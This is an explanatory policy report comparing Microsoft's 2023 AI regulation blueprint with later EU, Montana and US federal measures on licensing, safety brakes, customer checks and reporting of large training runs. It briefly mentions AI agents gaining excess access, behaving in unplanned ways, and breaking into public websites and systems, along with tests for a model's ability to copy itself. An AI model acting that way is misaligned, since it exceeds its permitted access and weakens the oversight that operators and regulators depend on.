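Neither the EU nor Montana enacted all four of Microsoft's steps, and the US federal guidance is voluntary. The texts also differ on whether anything must take over when the AI stops.

| Text | Legal force | Ability to stop the AI | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's blueprint, 2023 | Proposal | Yes, in the system and in the data centre | Not specified |
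| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding on infrastructure AI from 2 December 2027 | Yes | The AI must halt in a "safe state" |
| Montana bill as introduced, 2025 | Never in force in this form | Yes | Yes |
| Montana Right to Compute Act as signed, 2025 | Binding | Not required | Not required |
| US and allied guidance, December 2025 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |

The EU's AI Act is the binding text closest to Microsoft's proposal. *Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's rule on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to notice unexpected behaviour, override the system's output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, which is the danger with AI that only makes recommendations.

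Article 14 is also clearer than the blueprint about who builds the brake. The provider, usually the developer, must build safeguards into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the organisation using it to apply, or do both. The article does not require a second brake in the data centre, and it does not define a safe state, which is the hardest part of the problem for a grid.

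These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU's class of systems also differs from Microsoft's, which consists of AI that controls critical infrastructure. The EU's annex of high-risk uses, as SpringLex (2024) reproduces it, covers AI intended as "safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guide is AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. That system might not meet Microsoft's criteria, because it protects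 a building but does not run a large network.

It is less clear whether the EU rules cover the AI that balances the grid. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that "directly protect" the infrastructure, people or property. AI that decides how much each power station produces has a different main purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment, adds that AI intended only for performance optimisation or automation has no safety function, and a provider might describe its grid software in those terms.

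But under another rule in the amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its only purpose is optimisation. A failure that cut power to homes and hospitals would endanger both, so the Act probably covers the grid AI. Some doubt remains because the Commission's guidelines are still in draft, and *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the guidelines' test for infrastructure as "a narrow gateway" that requires a system to meet several conditions at once.

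The amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but left those in critical infrastructure to national authorities. For example, if OpenAI sold a power grid system that ran on its own model, national authorities would supervise it.

Montana came close to requiring a safety brake but dropped the requirement. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it, covered infrastructure that AI controlled "in whole or in part". The organisation using the AI had to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time, and had to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause before carrying one out. The bill was more specific about fallback than Microsoft's blueprint, requiring the organisation to test a plan for running the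 facility without AI and to review the plan every year.

Legislators removed all these duties before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes account of the NIST framework or another recognised standard. A plan prepared under federal rules also meets the requirement. The organisation has to write the policy after it starts using the AI, whereas Microsoft wanted safety measures in the design. The duty applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision". The Act does not define that term, so a company could argue that it excludes a routine command to a power station.

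The change may also make it harder for Montana to require brakes later. The Act mainly protects a right to own and use computing resources, which the state may restrict only for a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down infrastructure AI as such an interest, but the final version lists the risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could still defend a shutdown rule, but it could not cite the text for support. Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025), a page in the news site's bill tracker, still uses the bill's old title, which describes the measure as requiring shutdowns, although the final version dropped that requirement.

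The Department of Homeland Security took a voluntary approach. Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reports that the department and its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board published a framework of roles and responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure on 14 November 2024. The framework covers the 16 sectors Microsoft had mentioned and divides responsibilities among five groups, including cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators. Microsoft had also wanted to divide duties by each company's role, but the department did not necessarily take the idea from Microsoft. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports that Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas called industry "intensely engaged" in the work and left it to companies to adopt the framework.

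CISA's guidance of December 2025 covers fallback in much more detail than Microsoft's blueprint, but it too is voluntary. CISA thanks BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and some Australian infrastructure organisations for contributing, and does not name Microsoft.

CISA is also more cautious than Microsoft about using AI at all. It tells operators to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before they choose AI, and to limit AI's direct control of equipment when no person is involved in the decision. Microsoft would have let foundation models such as GPT-4 run infrastructure if they had safety brakes. CISA says large language models, which include GPT-4, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants, because they can invent plausible but false information.

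On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and allied agencies published further guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. CISA noted that organisations were increasingly using agents in critical work. It warned that an agent might gain too much access or behave in ways nobody had planned, and that it might be unclear who was accountable for its actions.

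## The dispute over licensing in 2023

Microsoft argued for a licence partly because of risks within its own industry. It credited American developers with high safety standards, but those standards were voluntary and developers could relax them. Microsoft also expected some developers to use AI as a weapon and others to underestimate the dangers. A licence would do more about careless developers than malicious ones, because a regulator can find a careless applicant's mistakes.

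### The fuller case for a licence

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published in July, made the argument at greater length. Its 24 authors worked at universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They included Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, although authorship did not commit him or the company to every claim.

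They gave three reasons for special rules. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and its developer may not notice them. Once many people use the model, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week others had posted them on several public websites. Even without a leak, competitors commonly reproduced or improved on a new result within one to two years.

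All three reasons favour acting before release. Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, a regulator can fine the company but cannot recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered requiring a licence to deploy a model widely, similar to the approval a drug needs before sale. They thought a licence to develop a model might also be necessary, because thieves can steal it before release and a company can use it internally without releasing it. American law already had precedents for controlling development. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before its test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

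*Frontier AI Regulation* supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. It said that the models then in use did not yet appear to pose such a risk, and that licensing them could burden developers excessively. The paper therefore strongly supports preparing a licensing regime, but offers little support for applying one in 2023 to GPT-4, Microsoft's own example.

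They also wanted governments to develop safety standards and tests first, and to hire enough experts. A regulator that knows much less than the companies has to rely on them, so they can influence its decisions more easily.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments use licensing. A patient cannot judge in advance whether a surgeon is competent, and a government may not trust a nuclear operator's word about its own safety, so licensing requires someone to check. The evidence that this works is mixed. Some studies found that licensing improved the quality of previously unregulated health care, while others found that stricter requirements brought smaller and smaller gains.

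A licence also requires a test that applicants can pass or fail. Car crash tests imitate common accidents, but a foundation model has no particular task, so its examiners do not know which accidents to imitate. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) likewise found in *An FDA for AI?* that drug-style approval would fit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically, because the product is difficult to define and some of the risks are too uncertain to be given a probability.

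Updates also complicate licensing, because developers change their models often and a change can fix one fault while introducing another. Guha and colleagues asked how large an update must be before the developer has to apply again. Microsoft's blueprint had no rule for this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to let makers of medical devices that use AI describe some future updates in their first application, but such a plan is easier to write for a device with one purpose than for a general model.

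Some critics thought licensing would do too little. Brookings, a Washington research institute, published an argument that licensing alone could not provide effective oversight, especially if it covered only the largest models.

### Would licences protect Microsoft from competitors?

The most common objection was regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. In *Microsoft*, a Fortune article published on the day of the launch, Kahn (2023) reported fears that large companies would use licensing requirements to keep competitors out. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* noted that Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on AI governance, which few other companies could match. Smaller companies and researchers worried that they could not afford to comply, according to Axios (2023).

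The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, described the industry's lobbying for licences as itself regulatory capture. They expected licensed companies to gain influence over policy as well as more sales, because they could dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

Evidence from other industries gives some support to these fears. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, and research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health care occupations. The drug figure includes the cost of research, so it does not show how much approval adds. US antitrust officials were also sceptical of the AI industry's calls for regulation, according to MLex's *AI industry's calls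 for regulation fail to strike chord*.

Microsoft stood to gain from licensing in two ways. It was OpenAI's partner and sold access to GPT-4, so it would benefit if competing models took longer to reach the market. It also owned the kind of data centre that the law would require. A start-up with a powerful model but no licensed data centre would have to build one or rent from a company such as Microsoft.

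Microsoft's blueprint partly answers this criticism. The licence would apply only to a "small number" of very advanced models, and companies other than the largest cloud providers could license their own data centres. Altman denied that OpenAI wanted regulatory capture. Senator Josh Hawley, who was drafting a licensing proposal, told Axios he had in mind something closer to disclosure than to a "hugely onerous regime".

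One way to test the charge is to ask how each of Microsoft's terms would have affected the company.

| Term | Burden on Microsoft | Advantage to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for highly capable models | OpenAI might have to delay or restrict models that Microsoft sells | Competitors at the same level need a licence too, and most have fewer compliance staff |
| Licence for data centres | Security duties and reports to the regulator | More demand for licensed sites, which Microsoft could supply early |
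| Customer checks | Cost, and perhaps lost customers | Large cloud companies already run similar checks |
| Industry advice on the threshold | Staff time | Influence over which competitors need a licence |
| Mostly existing law for applications | Few new duties | Most of its own AI products need no licence, though the same is true for start-ups |

The model licence would have burdened OpenAI and Microsoft first, since they had the leading model. The threshold would have determined how much it held back smaller competitors. At the rate per chip in the European Commission's example, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 57 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour costs $2, the run costs about $114 million. A compliance team costing $6 million would add about 5%, which would be unlikely to stop a company that could afford the run. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the run costs about $11 million, and the same team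 would add more than 50%. A threshold low enough to cover GPT-4 would have been close to 10²⁵ FLOP.

Delay could hurt a start-up more than staff costs. The blueprint set no deadline for the regulator's decision, and a start-up with one model may have nothing else to sell while it waits, whereas Microsoft can still sell Office.

Microsoft left open whether existing models would be exempt from licensing. An exemption would have been the most valuable term for the company, because GPT-4 could have stayed on sale without a licence while a competitor that built an equally capable model had to apply for one.

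The charge is therefore fair as a description of the likely effect, particularly with a low threshold or an exemption for GPT-4. It does not prove Microsoft's motive, because a company that sincerely wanted licences for safety might have proposed much the same terms. Microsoft could have made the charge less plausible by including protections for competitors, but its licensing proposal contained none of those suggested by Anderljung and colleagues: subsidies for smaller developers, a waiting period before officials could work for the companies they had regulated, and powers to stop licensed companies from abusing their dominance.

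Paul Barrett, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, told Axios that AI companies might welcome regulation in general and then find something wrong with every bill, as social media companies had done. CyberScoop reported a similar comparison with Meta, which had called for regulation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data.

### Could a regulator keep up with falling costs?

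Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licences would not work. Malicious developers would not apply, so the government would have to find them by monitoring data centres. As training became cheaper, more places could train a model of a given capability, so monitoring would have to become "increasingly draconian" and would require unprecedented international cooperation. They thought licences could provide a delay of a few years at most.

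They gave two examples. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. Falcon, one of the best open language models of mid-2023, needed only 384 GPUs for 60 days, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. That is about 553,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the hourly prices they quoted, so their estimate holds only for prices near the bottom of the range.

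Later research supports their prediction for a fixed level of capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 2.83 a year, which is faster than the trend they relied on. At that rate, and with no change in chip prices, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost less than $1 million after about four and a half years. At the top of Barnett's range, a factor of 60 a year, the same drop would take little more than a year. The fall may be slower for developers who train at a modest scale, but "a few years" still looks like a reasonable forecast.

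The most advanced models, by contrast, have become more expensive to train. Epoch AI's estimates, though uncertain, suggest that Anthropic used roughly 4 to 15 times as much compute for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4. A frontier training run also needs far more GPUs than Falcon did. Few companies can assemble that many, which supports Microsoft's claim that the regime would cover only a small number of developers at any one time.

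But Guha and colleagues expected more models to need a licence as the technology improved, and Epoch AI's forecast also suggests this. The regulator could have kept Microsoft's "small number" small only by raising the threshold, which would have exempted older capabilities from licensing just as more people could afford them.

How much this matters depends on what society does with the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan thought a few years did not justify extraordinary government powers. Anderljung and colleagues also worried that frontier models might one day be within reach of millions of people, and said that regulators might then need to concentrate on dangerous uses. Until then, society could prepare, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. The delay would be worthwhile if they did so before most people could train a model that helps design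 pathogens, but if nobody used the time, the licence would only postpone the danger.

Guha and colleagues went further and questioned whether language models were the right target. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots had named potential pandemic pathogens for students and explained how someone might make them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that tighter control of laboratories and materials might do more good. Their comparison is now dated because it used the chatbots of 2023. Google had criticized central regulation that year, but by June 2026 its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) cited recent advances in biology and cybersecurity as a reason for safeguards on frontier models.

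This objection is in some tension with the charge of capture. If anyone can train a powerful model and ignore the law, a licence does little to protect Microsoft from competition. Both objections hold only if the law stops honest competitors but misses dishonest ones. That is possible, since a start-up that wants business customers cannot easily hide its model, while a criminal group does not need to publicise its own. But enforcement would have to be strong enough to deter the start-up and too weak to find the criminals, so pressing either objection very hard weakens the other.

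### What would happen to open-weight models?

Kahn noted that developers of open-weight models could hardly carry out the customer checks. A start-up called Together had also proposed training large models on networks of spare computers, including people's laptops, which would bypass the big data centres.

Critics argued that restricting open models could make AI less safe. Guha and colleagues pointed to cybersecurity, where openness has helped outsiders find and repair flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan warned that when thousands of applications depend on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in the model can exploit it in all of them. They also warned that if many employers screen applicants with the same model, someone it wrongly rejects may be unable to get a job at any of them.

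Anderljung and colleagues accepted much of this. They called open-source AI an important public good that lowered costs and let academics hold developers to account. But they thought developers should perhaps hold back the weights of frontier models until they could show that release was safe, much as security researchers delay publishing a software flaw until the company has repaired it. The comparison is imperfect, because a software company can usually repair a flaw within months, but nobody knows how long it would take to make a dangerous model safe to release.

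Microsoft again replied that few models would need a licence, so most open-weight developers could carry on as before. This was a reasonable answer in 2023. Kahn reported that open models had often been able to mimic the large commercial ones, and Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to behave like ChatGPT. But Anderljung and colleagues cited later research suggesting that models adapted this way did not match the larger model's capabilities.

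The reply had become much weaker by late 2026, when the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. A threshold set just below the frontier would soon have covered open-weight models too. The leading open-weight models were also Chinese, and an American licence would not have stopped a Chinese developer from publishing its weights. Guha and colleagues had warned that developers abroad would be hard to control even if allies adopted similar rules. The United States could have forbidden its licensed data centres to run an unlicensed Chinese model. That would have limited commercial use in the country, but people could still have run copies on their own machines.

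### One new agency or the existing regulators?

Google opposed a single AI regulator in comments it sent to the US Commerce Department in June 2023. It preferred a "hub-and-spoke approach" to a "Department of AI" (quoted in Newsio, 2023). Under this approach, a central agency such as NIST would advise the existing regulators of banking, health care and other sectors, which would each oversee AI in their own field. Google argued that AI would raise different issues in each sector and that these regulators understood them best.

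The free-market R Street Institute's *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'* supported Google and objected to any system that treated new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent". However, the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* identified NIST's lack of regulatory authority as a weakness in the plan. NIST's AI framework was voluntary, so NIST, as the plan's hub, could only advise.

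Microsoft and Google agreed more than the phrase "Department of AI" suggests. Both wanted existing regulators to oversee applications, and Microsoft's blueprint quoted Google's May 2023 white paper on this point with approval. According to Kahn, the white paper also asked regulators to report gaps in the law and in their own capacity, which could have led to a new agency later. The companies disagreed mainly about powerful models and their data centres, for which Microsoft wanted a new regulator immediately.

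Academic critics raised a similar problem. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (November 2023) warned that an AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the work of agencies that already had powers over AI. The brief favoured reports of harmful incidents and independent audits under government oversight, which would not require a large increase in the government's capacity.

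An existing regulator can already have considerable expertise in AI. The FDA approved its first medical device with AI in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024, according to Guha and colleagues. A new agency would have to hire comparable experts or find a way to use the FDA's. But Guha and colleagues doubted that the FDA's methods and timetable would suit frontier models. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application still took about ten months in 2018.

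This evidence is strongest for AI with a known use. The FDA can judge software that reads X-rays because it knows what the software is for and what a mistake would do to a patient. Neither the FDA nor a banking regulator has that advantage with a general model that might help a hacker or a weapons designer. Without a new body, no particular regulator would have been responsible for such models.

Google later moved towards a new body as well, proposing in a June 2026 paper a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Developers of frontier models would become members, and 10²⁶ FLOP could be the first criterion until NIST or the FARO wrote one based on capability. Microsoft had also suggested in 2023 starting with a compute criterion and later replacing it with one based on capability. Before releasing a materially new model,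 a developer would attest that it had followed its own published safety rules and tested the model properly, and independent auditors would check its procedures every year. Google still wanted existing law to govern most other AI. That July, Fortune (2026) reported that critics of US policy were complaining of something like a licensing regime without legislation or clear rules.

Google's change of position supports Microsoft's view that frontier models needed their own regulator, but it does not settle whether they needed a licence. In the near term, a FARO member would vouch for its own model rather than wait for permission to release it. The plan is also easier to criticise as regulatory capture than Microsoft's was, because the companies would pay for their regulator and have representatives on its board alongside independent directors, and the audit reports would stay confidential.

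## What Washington adopted from the blueprint, 2023 to 2025

The US government never introduced a licence for AI models or for the US data centres that run them. The Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from AI companies, required reports on the largest training runs, and proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers. In its last week, it also issued a rule that tied exports of AI chips to security conditions. The Trump administration revoked the reporting requirement in January 2025 and withdrew the export rule in May.

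The table lists the federal measure closest to each of Microsoft's main proposals. OpenAI, academics and members of Congress were asking for similar things, so a resemblance does not show that officials took the idea from Microsoft.

| Microsoft's proposal | Nearest federal measure | Binding? | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for highly capable models | Reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
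| The same | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for compulsory testing | No, a bill | Senators still seeking a vote in September 2026 |
| Licence for AI data centres | Security conditions for overseas data centres using US chips | Yes, but never enforced | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Know your customer | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | No, a draft rule | Not final when Biden left office |
| Know your content | Companies' promises to mark AI-made images and sound | No | No law has replaced them |
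| Registry of high-risk AI | Lists of federal agencies' own AI systems | Yes, for agencies | Still required |
| Purchasing rules based on the NIST framework | Rules on how agencies use and buy AI | Yes, for agencies | Rewritten in April 2025 |
| Safety brakes | CISA's guidance for infrastructure operators | No | Current |

### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find faults, share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights, and reward people who reported weaknesses. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-made images and sound, publish reports on each important new model,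 study risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of this resembled Microsoft's proposed licence conditions. For example, the tests were to cover help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and a model's ability to copy itself. But a company could still release a model that did badly in the company's own tests, and the text included no penalties, customer checks or public registry.

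The promises about particular models also applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released. The White House named GPT-4 among the existing models that a new one would have to surpass, so these voluntary promises did not cover GPT-4, Microsoft's example of a model that should need a licence. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration called the promises a first step towards binding obligations.

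Microsoft added 14 pledges of its own, some of which repeated the White House's. In them, it restated its support for licensing, a new regulator, know-your-customer (KYC) rules and a national registry. Its announcement, *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), highlighted the registry, while PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* singled out Microsoft's support for licensing as going beyond the White House pledge.

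On all these points, however, Microsoft promised only to "support the development" of a government scheme, which it could do by telling Congress it was in favour. It did not offer to publish a register of its own high-risk systems in the meantime, or to start the expanded customer checks before a law required them.

Other pledges covered Microsoft's own conduct. It would state in customer contracts that it followed the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Where applicable, it would encrypt model weights in storage and in transit, the kind of security duty it wanted a data-centre licence to impose. With Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, it would recommend testing standards clear enough for third parties to check independently, and report progress to the White House at the end of 2023.

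Microsoft also promised to fit safety brakes to any system it built that used a highly capable model to control critical infrastructure. This promise was narrower than its May proposal, which could have covered much smaller models.

### Smith's testimony and the senators' framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Altman in May. On 8 September they published a one-page framework for legislation, and Smith testified about it four days later.

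The framework, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would have to register. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, one of the protections against regulatory capture missing from Microsoft's blueprint.

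In his written testimony, Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step" and said Microsoft supported the framework's approach to licensing. He repeated that self-regulation alone was not enough and welcomed the senators' plan for testing before deployment.

Smith's wording was more cautious than in May, though. The blueprint had endorsed Altman's call for licences outright. Smith now said it was appropriate for Congress "to consider" licensing legislation, and that a licence "may require" notice of large training runs, risk assessments and checkpoints. He withdrew none of these conditions, but he left Congress more room to omit them.

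The framework also differed from the blueprint more than his praise suggested:

| | Microsoft's blueprint | Blumenthal-Hawley framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models that need a licence | A few highly capable models | Sophisticated general-purpose models, and models for high-risk uses |
| Data centres | Licence | No licence |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Safety brakes | A way to disengage AI that controls infrastructure | Measures for high-risk AI, including notice and a right to human review |
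| Lawsuits by people harmed | Not proposed | Yes |

Facial recognition shows most clearly how the blueprint and the senators differed on licensing. Under the blueprint, a company selling a modest facial recognition system would have followed mostly existing law, while the senators would have required it to register. Smith supported the senators' "risk-based approach for AI models and uses", but later in the same testimony he wrote that most models, which do a single task such as recognising patterns in images, did not need new legislation. He did not explain how to reconcile these positions on facial recognition.

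The two sides also used "safety brakes" to mean different things. Smith told the senators that their framework recognised the need for brakes on AI that controls power grids and traffic. Senator Blumenthal's office had used the term under the heading of protecting consumers and children, for measures such as telling people when AI was making a decision about them and letting them request a human review. Those measures would help someone refused a loan by a bank's software, but not an engineer trying to shut down a faulty grid controller.

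The blueprint had left unclear who should build the safety brakes. Smith said developers should build them in, and the organisations using the AI should have to prove they could operate them. He suggested that regulators start with highly capable systems, and acknowledged that few AI systems yet had enough control over infrastructure to need a brake. He wanted the rules ready before that changed.

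Smith went further than the blueprint on legal liability. The senators wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post, did not protect AI. He agreed that Congress should replace Section 230 with approaches better suited to AI. He did not comment on the proposal to let people sue AI companies for violations of privacy and civil rights.

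### From a licence to a testing bill

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. Congress never enacted the framework. On 29 September 2025, he and Hawley introduced a narrower bill. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) described it as evidence that both parties still wanted to address the biggest risks of AI.

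The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. In less than four months, fines at that rate would exceed the $114 million cost of the training run described earlier.

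This is close to a licence, but the bill gives the department no power to block a system because of bad results. The ban on deployment applies to developers who refuse to take part or to supply information. The department would give a participating developer a report on the risks it found. The energy secretary would have to send Congress recommendations within 360 days on subjects including licensing.

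The bill fills some gaps in Microsoft's blueprint. It sets a threshold and a penalty, and it counts the release of an open-source system as deployment, so a developer could not avoid the rules by publishing the weights. But it would be hard to keep up to date, because Congress would have to pass a law before a new definition of the systems it covers could take effect. A company could also use a system internally without "deploying" it, since the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody.

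The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Blackburn's office drafted a wider technology bill, one part of which has the same section headings, including one for the evaluation programme. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their own bill, citing recent cases of AI agents breaking into public websites and systems. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill before the election.

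### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 without waiting for Congress to legislate. The order directed dozens of federal actions on AI. Its reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to require information from companies.

The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from two groups: companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very powerful models, and organisations that had large computing clusters. It set thresholds that would apply until the department wrote its own:

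- models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations
- clusters in a single data centre that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second, with very fast connections between the machines

The lower figure for biological models reflected the fear that a fairly small one could help someone design a pathogen. It also partly addressed the criticism that a single compute threshold cannot cover every dangerous ability.

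The cluster threshold was high, equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Microsoft's Iowa supercomputer would have reached only about a tenth of the threshold even with 10,000 H100s. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. In practice it would take longer, because chips spend some time waiting for data.

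The larger of the two imaginary models described earlier shows how reporting differs from licensing. It exceeds the order's threshold, so its developer would have had to tell the government about the planned training, how the model would be protected from theft, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. If those tests showed that the model could help someone build a weapon, officials would have known, but the order gave them no power to forbid the release. Under Microsoft's proposal, the regulator could have refused a licence. The developer of the smaller model would not have had to report anything under the order.

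Reporting avoids some of the problems of licensing. A start-up does not have to wait for a decision, and the government does not need an agreed test of what is safe and can learn from the reports how a licence might work. But reporting only helps prevent harm if someone can act on the information, and for a privately owned model that would usually have been the developer.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to require reports. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report quarterly on relevant activities, including those planned for the next six months. The rule would have given a definite meaning to Microsoft's "advance notification". The department had not finalized it when Biden left office.

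### Identity checks for cloud customers

The order also covered foreign developers who rent computing power from American companies. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

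The draft rule was the closest any federal agency came to Microsoft's "know your customer" duty. Like the blueprint, it relied on cloud providers for information about training runs that the government could not otherwise see.

The draft rule was narrower than Microsoft's proposal in two ways. It covered only foreign customers, so an American criminal could have rented the same chips without a check. It also covered only people who rent cloud computers to run software of their choice, while Microsoft had also wanted someone to know who was using a finished model for sensitive purposes, even through another company's application.

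The Commerce Department's draft was clearer than the blueprint about who was responsible. It assigned the duty to the cloud provider and, abroad, to the reseller, whereas Microsoft had assigned it to different companies in different passages.

### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. This ended the instruction to collect reports on large models and computing clusters, and the proposed rule requiring quarterly reports no longer had an order to carry out. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could order similar reports without a new law.

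The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for only one part of the proposal on cloud customers, the duty to report the training of AI models. The identity checks rested on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term. The Commerce Department could therefore still have required the checks, but at that point it had only proposed them.

Several other measures close to the blueprint survived. The NIST framework predated the order and stayed in use as voluntary guidance. The AI Safety Institute, set up within NIST by the Biden administration, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It tested models by agreement with their developers. It came closest to the new regulator Microsoft had wanted, but it could not issue or refuse licences.

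Microsoft had also asked for an executive order on federal purchasing. Under Biden's order, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies in March 2024 to assess and monitor AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and it later issued separate rules on buying AI. The Trump administration replaced both sets of rules in April 2025 but kept requirements for testing and assessing "high-impact" AI. Agencies were responsible for meeting these requirements, and neither administration adopted Microsoft's plan for suppliers themselves to attest that they follow the NIST framework.

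The registry extended only to the government's own systems. Federal agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, under requirements that began with another Trump order in December 2020. Hospital patients and job applicants still had no public registry where they could look up a private organisation's AI.

The plan for shared research computing did better. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with contributions from Microsoft and other companies, and the pilot continued after the revocation.

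### The export rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule for advanced AI chips. It was the closest the government came to licensing data centres, but it applied only to sites abroad.

The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could import chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal. The rest, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, faced limits on the number of chips they could buy.

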